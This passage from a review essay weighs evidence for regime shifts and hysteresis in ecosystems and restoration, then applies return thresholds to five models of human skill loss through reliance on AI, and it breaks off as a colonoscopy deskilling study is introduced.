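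Federal agencies often sow burnt land before cheatgrass can take it over. Knutson, Pyke and colleagues (2014) compared 88 sites that managers had seeded after fires between 1990 and 2003 with unsown burnt land nearby. Sowing native perennial grasses increased their cover only where machines drilled the seed into the soil and the mix contained no competitive non-native grasses. Sagebrush did no better on sown land than on unsown land. Drilling reduced cheatgrass and similar annuals, but only at higher elevations, which tend to be cooler and wetter.

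These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the team chose sites with favourable soil that had burned only once since 1970. The team thought that managers of lower, drier land were unlikely to reach their goals by seeding alone, and might also have to kill the invasive plants or sow again after a dry year.

Foreign perennial grasses established more reliably. According to Archer and colleagues, successful sowings often become dense, long-lasting stands of almost a single species. These stands protect the soil, feed livestock and can keep out invasive annual grasses, but they also exclude native plants. Reef restorers would call this rehabilitation rather than restoration. It might also make later restoration harder, because managers would have to remove a durable competitor they had planted.

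Success rates for sowing in dry regions are somewhat better worldwide. Nancy Shackelford and colleagues (2021) collected results from 174 sites on six continents. When researchers first checked, every sown species was growing in almost a third of the treatments, while none was growing in 17 per cent of the projects. The sown species also declined as projects aged, so the share with a lasting plant community must be smaller than the early counts. A project with a few seedlings has not necessarily met its target, which might be a certain amount of forage, less cheatgrass or enough sagebrush for wildlife.

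### Rebuilding prairie

Restored plants are more likely to establish in the wetter Midwest, where people have also been restoring prairie for longer. In the 1930s, workers began planting prairie on former farmland at the University of Wisconsin's arboretum in Madison, where Kentucky bluegrass, a common pasture grass, competed with the new plants. Trials there by John Curtis and Max Partch (1948) showed that burning set back the bluegrass and helped the prairie species. Fire has been a standard part of prairie restoration ever since.

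However, fire cannot supply missing species. The ecologists who studied Cedar Creek's abandoned fields suggested a combination of burning, sowing, cutting hay to remove excess nitrogen, and bringing back lost animals. Each measure deals with a different obstacle, and the grassland experiments described earlier give some support to the first three.

Konza Prairie provides the best evidence for bringing back a lost animal. Zak Ratajczak and colleagues (2022) reported that reintroduced bison roughly doubled the number of native plant species in plots of 10 square metres, compared with ungrazed prairie. The number kept rising for 29 years and stayed high through a severe drought. Cattle increased the number of species by less than half as much, but they grazed only during the growing season while the bison stayed all year, so timing may explain part of the difference.

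Grazing was the pressure to remove in the Chihuahuan Desert, but on this prairie it was part of the regime that people had lost. Most of Konza has also never been ploughed, so the plants that spread when the bison returned were already there, an advantage that managers could not have recreated on a former maize field.

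## Comparisons across many ecosystems

Lake Veluwe and the Jamaican reefs became famous because they changed dramatically. Such cases show how a regime shift can happen and how hard it can be to reverse, but not how common these shifts are. Three research teams have looked for thresholds and alternative stable states across large collections of published studies or monitoring data, and all three found much less evidence of them than the famous cases would suggest.

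### Freshwater studies that reported a shift

*Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems* (Capon and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 135 papers that used terms for sudden change. This selection should have favoured the theory of regime shifts, because researchers who saw only gradual change had less reason to use such terms. The team still found little good evidence of regime shifts, except in shallow temperate lakes.

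The review identified three common problems. Researchers used the terms inconsistently. Many datasets were too short or too coarse to distinguish a lasting shift from an ecosystem's normal variation. Few studies showed how the supposed pressure had caused the change.

These are weaknesses in the evidence, and a poorly documented shift may still be real, so the review can't establish how many lakes and rivers have two regimes.

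### Thresholds in 4,601 comparisons

In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (2020), Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues combined 4,601 results from 36 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. Each result compared an ecosystem under some pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or fishing, with one under less pressure or none. The team could not raise the pressure on a single site step by step, so it compared results from many sites under different levels of pressure.

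They tested each of the 36 meta-analyses in three ways. First, they checked whether the response changed as pressure rose, and in 23 it did. Second, they checked whether the responses became more varied, as they should if some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others have not. The variation changed significantly in eight meta-analyses, but in two of these it shrank, and in three it grew only at the most extreme pressure. The other three, on the effects of land-use change on mammal numbers, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on respiration by microbes, were consistent with a threshold. Third, they looked for two separate clusters of responses, which would be stronger evidence of two regimes, and found them in none of the 36.

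The team also ran the tests on simulated data with known thresholds. The tests worked well when the data had no random variation, but moderate random variation made the test for clusters almost useless. The test for greater variation also failed quickly, unless every simulated ecosystem had the same threshold. Real ecosystems vary a great deal, so these tests would probably have missed most thresholds even if thresholds were common.

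Hillebrand and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out thresholds, but argue that a threshold nobody can detect is a poor basis for environmental limits. People may also treat any pressure below such a threshold as safe, although some ecosystems in the data changed more than fivefold under the weakest pressures.

Lade and colleagues (2021) replied that pooling many ecosystems can hide thresholds that differ from one to another. Suppose ten lakes each jump from 10 to 90 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre, the first at 60 micrograms of phosphorus, the next at 70, and so on up to 150. The average rises by 8 micrograms at each step, so the change looks gradual even though every lake jumped. The individual readings would still form two clusters, at 10 and 90. But real lakes differ in how green they get and fluctuate from year to year, which can fill the gap between the clusters.

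They also argue that knowing roughly where a threshold lies, or only that one exists, can improve decisions. In experiments with Colombian fishing communities, this knowledge was enough to keep people from overusing a shared resource. A manager who ignores partial evidence of a threshold may cause damage that is hard or impossible to reverse.

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "threshold". *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* calls threshold responses common, and its examples include ecosystems that absorb a lot of disturbance with little loss of function. A forest might lose many trees to insects before its growth falls sharply. This response is a steep curve, which may or may not have a fold. The analysis by Hillebrand and colleagues is also a limited guide to restoration, because it did not test whether ecosystems recover at a lower pressure than the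 one at which they collapsed.

### Shallow lakes over several years

Shallow lakes are the strongest case for alternative stable states, so a negative result there matters more. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) analysed 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes with mean depths under 3 metres, including 780 in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States. They compared chlorophyll with the phosphorus and nitrogen in the water, first for single summers and then for averages of up to five years.

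Weather and changing fish numbers make algae vary from year to year, and averaging reduces that variation. Averaging over more years should therefore reveal two distinct groups if lakes have two regimes, or move the points closer to a single line if they have one. The team confirmed this with simulated lakes, including some that switched regimes partway through their records.

The real lakes resembled the simulated ones with a single regime. Phosphorus explained 44 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll in single summers and 83 per cent in five-year averages. Much of this improvement came from a change in the sample, because only 99 lakes had records long enough for a five-year average. In those lakes, phosphorus already explained 70 per cent of the variation in single summers, so averaging added only 13 of the 39 percentage points. But the lakes also showed no sign of forming two groups,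 either in their chlorophyll levels or in how far they deviated from the line relating chlorophyll to phosphorus. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the theory "does not stand the test of time".

They accept that plants help keep water clear, but claim that such effects even out over three to five years, after which nutrients largely determine the amount of algae. They attribute slow recoveries to long-lived fish, old phosphorus in the sediment and other lags.

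However, their main measure was algae, and a lake can be murky for other reasons. Lake Veluwe would seem to have recovered quickly on a graph of chlorophyll against phosphorus, although stirred-up mud kept it murky for years.

They also used the phosphorus concentration in the lake, which the regime itself can affect, instead of the supply from outside. In the lake equation with b = 0.52 and a supply of 0.05, the green state has ten times as much phosphorus in the water as the clear one. If algae increase in proportion to phosphorus, both states fall on the same straight line on a plot of algae against phosphorus, even though the supply is identical. The test for two groups of chlorophyll levels might still detect the two states, but this would be harder if the lakes had many different supplies.

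The simulated lakes were also easier to classify than real ones, because their two regimes existed at every nutrient level. In theory, both regimes are possible only in an intermediate range, such as 50 to 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre. Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis over a narrower nutrient range and found broadly the same pattern, but only 27 lakes had five-year averages in that range.

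Averaging could also blur real shifts. If a lake alternates between ten clear years and ten green ones, four in ten of its five-year averages will mix clear and green years. Blurring is probably not the main explanation, because the tests still detected two regimes in simulations where some lakes switched.

Given the study's results, it is unlikely that a large share of shallow lakes spend years in two very different states at the same phosphorus concentration. To set a target, managers need to know whether plants return at the same nutrient supply at which they disappeared, and the study does not show this.

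Much longer records can give a different impression. *Measuring components of ecological resilience in long-term ecological datasets* introduces a set of sediment studies, several of which found that ecosystems had reorganised in response to outside changes. Five-year averages smooth out ordinary fluctuations, while a sediment core can capture an event that happens once in several centuries. But an abrupt change in a core does not show whether the ecosystem would have returned along the same path.

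### Which cases researchers study and publish

Lade and colleagues cite the Regime Shifts Database as part of the evidence for thresholds. Biggs, Peterson and Rocha (2018) describe this online database, which covers about 30 general types of regime shift and more than 300 individual cases. The database is useful for comparing causes and feedbacks, but it has no matching list of ecosystems that changed gradually, so it cannot show how common regime shifts are.

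The number of entries in such a collection also does not show how many ecosystems have hysteresis. Walker and Meyers (2004) deliberately included several kinds of shift in an earlier database, including some in systems with only one stable state, to help managers learn to tell the kinds apart.

In *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science*, Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022) argue that ecologists too often count the studies that support a theory rather than working out what share of all relevant studies support it. They attribute this partly to journals preferring a clear example of a new idea to a messy study of its limits. The paper is also an attempt to bring the two sides together, written by a group that includes Hillebrand and researchers from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, where three of the four people who wrote the 2021 reply worked.

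Even modestly selective publication can distort the record. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 lakes, 50 shift abruptly and 950 change gradually. If researchers published half of the abrupt cases but only a tenth of the gradual ones, the literature would contain 25 abrupt shifts and 95 gradual changes. Abrupt shifts would then make up 21 per cent of the published cases, but only 5 per cent of all cases. Nobody knows the real publication rates.

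Norberg and colleagues also point out that critics examine negative results more harshly than positive ones, often objecting that the data were unsuitable. Some objections to the 902-lake study are of this kind, and positive studies deserve the same scrutiny.

Research on restoration has similar biases. Disappointing projects may go unpublished, as probably happened with fish removal, and teams may choose promising sites, as in the Great Basin seeding study. Published success rates are therefore probably higher than the success rate at ordinary sites.

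### How complete recovery is

Holly Jones and colleagues (2018) pooled 400 studies of ecosystems recovering from large disturbances such as oil spills, logging and farming. Most were improving, but few had recovered completely, and progress slowed over time. Active restoration, such as planting, did not make recovery faster or more complete than ending the disturbance alone.

This comparison is hard to interpret because managers do not choose sites at random. They have little reason to plant trees where a forest is already growing back, so they are more likely to intervene where recovery has stalled. If the treated sites started in worse condition, an equal result could mean the treatment worked. Few of the studies compared the two approaches at the same place after the same disturbance, so Jones and colleagues urged caution.

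Leighton Reid and colleagues (2018) found clear evidence of this bias in research on tropical forests. Studies of natural regrowth usually took place where young forest was already present, while studies of tree planting covered a wider range of sites, including some without any forest, where trees might never have returned on their own.

An overall average can also hide large differences between sites with different obstacles to recovery. Many of the disturbances in the analysis, such as logging or an oil spill, can stop completely. Waiting is most likely to work when the disturbance has stopped, even in an ecosystem with hysteresis, as long as the return threshold is above zero. It may achieve much less in a lake that still receives half its former phosphorus.

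Jones and colleagues recommend trying natural recovery first, then addressing specific obstacles if progress is too slow. This is reasonable where waiting does little harm, but riskier where delay makes the damage worse, as on bare soil that continues to erode.

David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues (2017) measured what is lost in the meantime. They used data from 3,035 plots around the world to compare recovering ecosystems with undisturbed ones:

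| Measure | Average yearly shortfall during recovery |
|---|---|
| Number of organisms | 46–51% |
| Diversity of species | 27–33% |
| Carbon cycling | 32–42% |
| Nitrogen cycling | 31–41% |

A recovery debt is the shortfall that accumulates while an ecosystem recovers. If a wetland cycles 35 per cent less carbon than an undisturbed one for 20 years, it loses the equivalent of seven years of normal carbon cycling, even if it then recovers fully.

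These figures are averages over the recovery period, so any slow recovery would make them large, with or without hysteresis. They do not show that ecosystems stay permanently at a lower level. Several researchers worked on both analyses, so the two are not fully independent.

### Diagnosing a site before acting

Managers have to choose a treatment despite this uncertainty. Suding and Hobbs warned in 2009 that many were adopting threshold models without weighing the evidence for them. A manager who wrongly assumes a threshold may pay for an unnecessary intervention or give up on a site that only needs time, but waiting for a site that will not recover by itself may waste decades.

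Suding and Hobbs suggest looking for the interactions that keep a site as it is. They expect thresholds to be more likely where a few species strongly affect the rest, or where the species that arrive first can exclude later ones. Plants that hold soil in place are another warning sign, because the ground may erode once they die.

Finding a feedback is not enough to diagnose hysteresis, though. In the lake equation, even lakes without a fold recycle phosphorus from their sediment.

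Maes, Perring and colleagues (2024), in *Explore before you restore*, turn these ideas into four questions for managers to answer before planning a project. Has an abrupt shift already happened? Is one likely soon? Is there evidence of hysteresis? Which feedbacks maintain the present regime, and which would maintain the desired one? The answers lead to different plans:

| Diagnosis | Suggested plan |
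|---|---|
| No abrupt shift has happened or seems likely | Stop the damage and let the site recover, with some help if recovery is slow |
| A shift has happened or is close, without evidence of hysteresis | Bring the pressure back below the level that causes the shift, and add other measures if needed |
| A shift has happened or is close, with evidence of hysteresis | Stop the damage and disrupt the feedbacks that maintain the degraded regime, usually with several measures at once |

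The right way to restore a site can depend on its history, as it does in the Amazon's floodplain forests. After one wildfire, a forest loses most of the seeds stored in its soil, but it can recover if managers prevent another fire. After a second fire, the land stays open and comes to resemble savanna. Fewer trees produce fewer seeds, which keeps tree cover low. Managers then need to sow trees, improve the soil and prevent erosion as well as keep fire out.

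Managers rarely get official guidance on this kind of choice. Maes and colleagues searched international restoration guidelines and found 298 uses of "resilience" but none of "regime shift". The guidelines generally treated resilience as desirable, although a degraded regime can also be resilient.

The third question is the hardest to answer because species lists, soil tests and water clarity can show that a site has changed, but not whether it would recover if left alone. Maes and colleagues sometimes blur this distinction. For example, they attribute the slow recovery of heavily grazed grasslands, which can take 100 years or more, to hysteresis. But if the grass eventually returns without any further cut in grazing, that is a lag under the stricter definition rather than hysteresis.

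A small trial can provide better evidence. A manager could leave some plots alone, reduce the pressure further on others, and sow or clear a third set. If only the sown plots recover, a shortage of seed is the likely obstacle. The results may not hold for the whole site, but the trial costs much less than treating all of it for the wrong problem.

Sha, Xu and colleagues (2024) say in *Alternative stable states and ecological restoration* that restorers still need to identify return thresholds correctly. They recommend weakening the feedbacks that maintain the degraded state or strengthening those that help recovery. Managers can start on this before they know the exact threshold, but they may not know how large an intervention they will need.

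### Where the kinds of evidence agree and clash

Researchers disagree mainly about how common hysteresis is. Neither Hillebrand's team nor Davidson's compared the pressure at which an ecosystem collapsed with the pressure at which it recovered. Ling and colleagues made that comparison for kelp forests, but they used reefs where shifts had already occurred, so their result can't show how many reefs are prone to shifts. In a fairer test, researchers would choose lakes before anyone knew how they would respond, then record nutrient supply, plants and algae in each as the supply rose and fell.

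| Evidence | What it supports | Where it agrees with other evidence | Where it clashes or falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | A few known feedbacks can produce two regimes, with an overshoot from almost nothing to 100 per cent | Lake records also show that treatments often fail to last if the pressure stays high | The result depends on assumed curves, and the 902-lake study found no sign of two regimes |
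| Experiments | The starting state can decide the outcome, as in Moorea's lagoon | Like the kelp surveys, the Moorea cages show that restoring a regime can take more than protecting it | Before 2005, conclusive tests found alternative states in 10 of 12 laboratory experiments but only 3 of 9 in the field |
| Long records of single sites | Recovery can take decades, and Lake Veluwe's stoneworts returned at about half the phosphorus level at which they had vanished | Pooled studies also find slow and incomplete recovery | Lag or a second pressure can look like hysteresis, and the best-known sites may be unusual |
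| Comparisons across many sites | Most ecosystems respond gradually on average, and few recover completely | Long records also show gradual recovery in many lakes | Kelp surveys found a large gap between collapse and return, while most other comparisons did not measure one |

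## Models of dependence on AI and the return to unaided work

Five papers from 2026 apply the idea of a return threshold to AI, each with a mathematical model in which skill, or a broader ability to adapt, grows with practice and fades when people rely on AI. In four of the models, the loss of skill makes AI more attractive. In the fifth, the modeller sets the amount of AI use, and the feedback arises because a weakened ability is harder to rebuild. The desired regime is a population that can do its work unaided, and the pressure is some measure of how useful or available AI is. All five models allow two regimes under the same conditions, but they differ widely in how far the pressure must fall before people return to unaided work. In one version, AI has to become only slightly less useful. In two of the models, a fully dependent population stays dependent however weak or little used AI becomes.

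### Copying colleagues who use AI

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, model a population in which everyone does the same kind of task, either unaided or with AI. An unaided worker's reward equals their skill, which is 1 for an expert and 0 for someone who has lost it completely. An AI user's reward is b − cx, where b is the basic benefit of AI, x is the share of people who use it, and c measures how much value AI-assisted work loses when many people produce similar output. From time to time, each person compares rewards with a randomly chosen colleague and tends to copy them if they are doing better.

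Skill rises towards 1 during unaided work and falls towards 0 during AI use, so the average skill in a settled population is 1 − x. If everyone had this average skill, the advantage of using AI would be

b − cx − (1 − x) = b − 1 + (1 − c)x

With c = 0.25 and b = 0.6, the advantage of using AI is −0.40 when nobody uses it and +0.35 when everybody does, so each way of working is better when everybody already works that way. If b rises slowly, adoption jumps when b reaches about 0.925. If b then falls, adoption stays high until b reaches about 0.325, an overshoot of 65 per cent relative to the value at which adoption jumped.

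Assuming that everyone has the same skill, however, overstates how hard it is to return to unaided work. Frigerio and colleagues also simulated 4,000 people with individual skill levels. The people working unaided were better than average because they had been practising, so AI users saw them doing well and copied them. A version of the theory that allows for this agrees well with the simulations. It puts the collapse threshold at 0.96 and the return threshold at 0.79, an overshoot of only 18 per cent.

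The gap between 65 and 18 per cent comes from ρ, the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people change their way of working. The figure is 65 per cent when ρ is close to zero, because people then switch back and forth so often that everyone's skill stays near the average, and 18 per cent when ρ is about 1. The hysteresis disappears when ρ is above about 2.8.

The overshoot also depends on how similar AI-assisted work is. More varied output reduces c, so AI users have less reason to work unaided to stand out. With ρ at 1, reducing c from 0.25 to 0.10 hardly affects the collapse threshold but lowers the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65, which raises the overshoot to 32 per cent.

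### Why the speed of relearning matters most

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) analyses a very similar model, first without any penalty for similar output. Experts start adopting AI only when b exceeds 1, the point at which AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work. The return threshold depends on what happens to one person who gives up AI when nobody in the population has any skill left.

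That person begins with a skill of zero and earns little. After a time t, their skill has risen to 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of relearning. Meanwhile they may go back to AI, or a colleague may copy them and give up AI too. Unaided work spreads if each person who gives up AI wins over more than one colleague, on average, before going back. Lambiotte proves that this happens when the person's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than b. If rewards have only a weak influence on whom people copy, the return threshold is

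b = ρ/(1 + ρ)

This gives 0.29 when ρ is 0.4. With the stronger influence that Lambiotte assumes, the threshold is 0.32 and the overshoot is 68 per cent. Simulations support the result. When 20 unskilled people in a population of 10,000 gave up AI, their chance of winning over the majority vanished as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

The speed at which skill erodes does not affect the return threshold, because a fully dependent population has no skill left, however quickly it eroded. Relearning twice as fast raises that threshold to 0.49 and cuts the overshoot to 51 per cent. Slower erosion changes neither threshold, but it lets more people use AI before the population tips. At b = 0.6, a population whose skills have adjusted to its habits tips when about 71 per cent of people use AI. If skills erode four times as fast, it tips at 48 per cent. In this model, a tool that slows skill loss helps to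 prevent dependence but does not make it easier to reverse, as retraining does.

Average skill is a poor predictor of whether a population will become dependent on AI. Lambiotte started several populations at b = 0.6, with 70 per cent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some returned to unaided work and others became fully dependent, depending on how skill was divided between AI users and people working unaided. A given amount of skill mattered about three times as much among people working unaided as among AI users, whose skill kept fading until they switched back.

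### Random switching and a period of cheap AI

So far, people in Lambiotte's model change their way of working only by copying someone. In a second version, they make a small share of their decisions at random, which could represent newcomers, curiosity or an AI outage. The overshoot then shrinks:

| Share of decisions made at random | Adoption jumps above | Adoption collapses below | Overshoot |
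|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.00 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 0.5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 56% |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.48 | 41% |

Random switching makes both regimes less stable. In a dependent population, a few people keep returning to unaided work, where they regain some skill and their colleagues can copy them. The population's return to unaided work can therefore begin while AI is still fairly useful. Among experts, a few people keep switching to AI and losing some skill. When they switch back, they lower the average reward for unaided work, so adoption takes off when the benefit of AI is lower. The few unaided workers help a dependent population recover in much the same way as the few stands of pondweed that survived in the shallows of Müggelsee helped that lake recover.

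A temporary advantage can have a lasting effect. With 2 per cent of decisions made at random, Lambiotte raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, then returned it to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 time units, every simulated population returned to unaided work. When it lasted 17, every population was still dependent at the end of the simulation. Ending the low prices does not free a dependent population because 0.6 is still above the return threshold of 0.48. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months. With erosion a quarter as fast, the critical period is about 37 weeks.

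### When capacity has to rebuild itself

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems instead of their skill at one task. With the constants relabelled, this capacity, z, changes as

dz/dt = gsz²(1 − z) − d(1 − s)z

Here s is how much people explore for themselves, such as by diagnosing a fault or trying alternatives, and g and d are the rates of growth and decay. Capacity is squared in the growth term because Battu assumes that existing capacity helps people rebuild more of it. The general model allows any power above 1.

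In the numerical example, g is 4, d is 1, and AI assistance of intensity a, from 0 to 1, lowers exploration to s = 0.85 − 0.6a. The high-capacity state disappears when a exceeds 0.58. The zero-capacity state is stable at every level of AI use, including zero, so a population in that state has no threshold of AI use below which it recovers. Such a population resembles a lake that stays green even after its phosphorus supply stops.

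However, removing AI fails to restore capacity only if capacity has already fallen below the unstable steady state. Solving dz/dt = 0 with a = 0 gives 0.046 for that state and 0.954 for the healthy one, so removing AI would fail only after a population had lost about 95 per cent of its capacity.

Most of the decline therefore behaves like a lag. In the equation's solution with AI at full intensity, capacity falls from its healthy level to 0.10 in about 4.0 time units. One unit is the time in which completely unused capacity shrinks by 63 per cent. If people then stop using AI, capacity recovers to 0.90 in about 5.7 units without any retraining.

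The safety margin is smaller in a population that explores little to begin with. If s without AI were 0.60 instead of 0.85, the unstable state would be at 0.21 and the healthy one at 0.79, so a loss of 73 per cent would be enough to prevent recovery. The threshold also depends on the squared term. If the power were 1 instead of 2 and the other constants were unchanged, even a tiny remaining capacity would grow back once AI was gone.

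Battu defends the higher power by arguing that rebuilding a weak capability requires mentors, routines and institutional memory. This is plausible, but Battu does not measure it and describes the paper's figures as illustrations. The equation also leaves out hiring, which could bring in capacity from elsewhere. For a population below the threshold, Battu recommends direct intervention, such as apprenticeships, protected practice and retraining. In the model, AI would raise capacity if it encouraged exploration, for example by offering competing explanations for the user to assess.

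### Tools that people can learn from

A map and a satellite navigation system can guide a driver along the same route but leave the driver with different knowledge. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, explains this with a model of one person's competence and reliance on a tool. Competence grows with the share of the work the person does and decays with the share they hand over to the tool. Reliance grows when the tool is available, and grows much faster once competence drops below a critical level.

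The pressure in this model is the tool's availability, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the paper's constants, a well-trained person stays competent until availability reaches about 0.87, but a dependent person recovers only when it falls below about 0.38, an overshoot of 56 per cent. Someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent at any availability above 0.38, so Krakauer recommends teaching arithmetic before introducing calculators, and programming before AI coding tools.

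Recovery also depends on the tool's transparency, the share of its workings that a user can reconstruct. People can rebuild a map in their heads, but they can't see how satellite navigation calculated a route. In the model, a user's competence can't exceed the tool's transparency, and below a critical level of transparency it collapses no matter how skilled the user was before. The effect of language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can depend on how they are used. A user who reconstructs and checks an answer may learn a method from it, but one who simply accepts the answer does not.

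This ceiling is a questionable assumption about recovery, because the equation applies it even after the tool is gone. In the model, an expert navigator who lost the skill through satellite navigation could never regain it by practising without the device. However, Krakauer limits the model to people who always work with tools. Replacing the device with a paper map in a retraining course would raise the ceiling, so an opaque tool need not cause permanent loss if a more transparent one is available.

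### Recovery time after people stop using AI

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make the strongest claim about irreversibility. They argue that a society that delegated a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their equation for human capability, H, is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of tasks that people delegate, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. H appears in the learning term because people need some skill in order to learn more. The small constant ε allows for learning from scratch through education or training.

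Complete dependence, with H at 0 and D at 1, is stable however weak the AI is, so making AI less capable does not bring skills back. But suppose an authority removes AI altogether, which makes D zero. Starting from no capability at all, the time needed to reach a level H is then

t = ln[(H + ε)/(ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

With the paper's values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, capability reaches one half after about 92 time units. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000, apparently because it uses 1/(αε), which doesn't account for learning speeding up as skill returns. The main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε, which is much closer to the exact solution.

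Recovery time therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller only doubles the time to reach one half, from 92 units to 184. That time becomes infinite only if ε is exactly zero, which would mean no beginner could ever learn the skill.

The claim about centuries also requires forgetting to be much faster than learning. If a fully capable society delegates everything for ten years and then stops, the equation implies that it will return to half its original capability in less than 10β/α years, where β is the rate of forgetting and α is the rate of learning. For that limit to reach two centuries, forgetting would have to be at least 20 times as fast as learning. When Park and colleagues fitted the same equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, forgetting was only about a third as fast as learning.

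People could still become dependent again if AI returned too early, because in this model they delegate more whenever AI is more capable than they are. Removing AI temporarily works only if skills have recovered far enough by the time AI returns, just as a lake treatment has to move the lake past its unstable state.

Park and colleagues also simulated compulsory practice, with AI at 90 per cent of expert capability. Average human capability ended at 0.31 when people had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, and at 0.16 without that rule. The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated only about a tenth of their tasks, so the simulation tested prevention and does not show that the rule would rescue people who were already dependent.

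Park and colleagues are more cautious about their evidence than about their conclusions. They accept that existing data support their rates of forgetting but not the existence of a threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

### Assumptions behind the thresholds

The five models measure pressure in different ways, so their thresholds are not directly comparable, but the overshoots give an idea of how much they disagree:

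| Model | Pressure | Collapse threshold | Return threshold | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues, average skill | Benefit of AI, where expert work is worth 1 | 0.925 | 0.325 | 65% |
| Same model, individual skills | Same | 0.96 | 0.79 | 18% |
| Lambiotte, almost no random switching | Same | 1.00 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Same model, 2% of decisions at random | Same | 0.82 | 0.48 | 41% |
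| Krakauer | Availability of the tool | 0.87 | 0.38 | 56% |
| Battu | Intensity of AI assistance | 0.58 | None | No cut is enough |
| Park and colleagues | Capability of AI relative to experts | 1 in the equations, about 0.85 in simulations | None | No cut is enough |

Ecologists had to demonstrate the feedbacks that keep a reef or lake in its degraded regime, for example by caging reefs to keep fish out. The feedback is built into the AI models as an assumption, though experiments support some of its links. In studies Krakauer cites, people remembered less when they expected to be able to look something up, and using an aid on one task made them more likely to use it on the next. But a feedback can be too weak to create two regimes, as in lakes that recycle phosphorus and still recover along the path by which they declined. Krakauer rates the evidence for two regimes as indirect.

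The fact that all five models produce two regimes is therefore weak evidence that real workplaces have them, but it does show that several mechanisms could produce them. Battu's threshold depends on the squared term and Krakauer's on a steep rise in reliance, much as the fold in the lake equation depends on an S-shaped curve. In the models by Lambiotte and by Frigerio and colleagues, imitation is enough to produce two regimes without either feature.

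Lambiotte also tested how far the result depends on the details. With some random switching and a modest penalty for similar output, both regimes were possible over a range of b values 0.24 wide. The range was still 0.20 wide when people copied only colleagues who earned more, but it shrank to 0.05 when AI users' rewards also depended substantially on their own skill. Experts may well get more out of AI than beginners do, in which case much of the hysteresis could disappear.

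Realistic rates of forgetting could also weaken hysteresis. Krakauer's fit to earlier research on unused skills gives cognitive skills a half-life of about 48 days. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, hysteresis disappears once people typically keep to one way of working for about four half-lives, or a little over six months, which does not seem a long time. However, this estimate assumes that people relearn as fast as they forget, and Lambiotte's results suggest that the return to unaided work depends on the speed of relearning rather than forgetting.

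The models treat AI itself less realistically. Both Frigerio and colleagues and Park and colleagues hold its performance fixed, while Lambiotte raises and lowers its benefit by hand. Authorities lowered the phosphorus supply to many lakes, but nobody is likely to make AI worse to restore people's skills. AI's performance has been rising. Park and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, averaged 96 per cent of expert performance across four professional and academic benchmarks, though they regard this as an upper limit for real work.

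If AI-assisted work becomes worth more than expert work and stays that way, Lambiotte's model without crowding has no stable unaided regime to return to. Retraining would then be like removing fish from a lake that still receives too much phosphorus. Skills would last only as long as someone kept organising or paying for practice. Access rules, prices and training are more realistic to change than AI's capability, but only Krakauer and Battu treat access or use as the pressure.

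Most of this work is about skill and barely addresses authority, though Krakauer does consider who sets the goals. If a goal is uncertain and the tool is better than the person at remembering, calculating and choosing what to do, the role of goal-setter passes to the tool. The person cannot take it back, because the tool's internal model is too large for anyone to learn. This conclusion follows largely from Krakauer's rule that the role goes to whichever party would reach the goal fastest. A hospital board may have the power to withdraw an AI system that none of its members could replace or fully understand, but the model has no term for that power.

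### Testing for a return threshold

Krakauer proposes raising and then lowering the availability of a tool for the same people, which is the strict test ecologists use. Battu suggests bringing groups to the same level of AI use by different routes and comparing how well they handle unfamiliar problems. Some groups, chosen at random, would also receive training to rebuild their capacity. If past use still affected performance and the training closed the gap, Battu would count this as support for hysteresis. But training would also speed up recovery from a mere lag, so the experiment would need an untrained group that gives up AI completely and is followed long enough to see whether it recovers on its own.

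They would also have to change the pressure slowly. In Lambiotte's simulations with 2 per cent of decisions made at random, the true overshoot is 41 per cent. If people reconsider their use of AI once a week, the fastest simulated rise and fall in its benefit would take about two years each way. In that run, adoption passed the halfway mark at a benefit of 1.11 going up and 0.19 coming down, an apparent overshoot of 83 per cent. The slowest change would take about 70 years each way, and it still gave an overshoot of 48 per cent. A study lasting a few years could therefore report a large gap between collapse and return that arose mostly because adoption lagged behind the change in benefit.

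## What happens when people and organisations stop relying on automation

To find a return threshold for AI dependence, researchers would have to follow people as they learn a skill, hand it over to a tool and then lose the tool. Krakauer notes that no study has yet measured competence and reliance together in one system. Most experiments test people only once, shortly after the tool is gone, so they can detect a loss of skill but cannot show whether it lasts. The best evidence on what happens later comes from Norwegian doctors who went back to working without AI.

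### Doctors who search for polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software ran only on certain days, so the same doctors still examined some patients without it.

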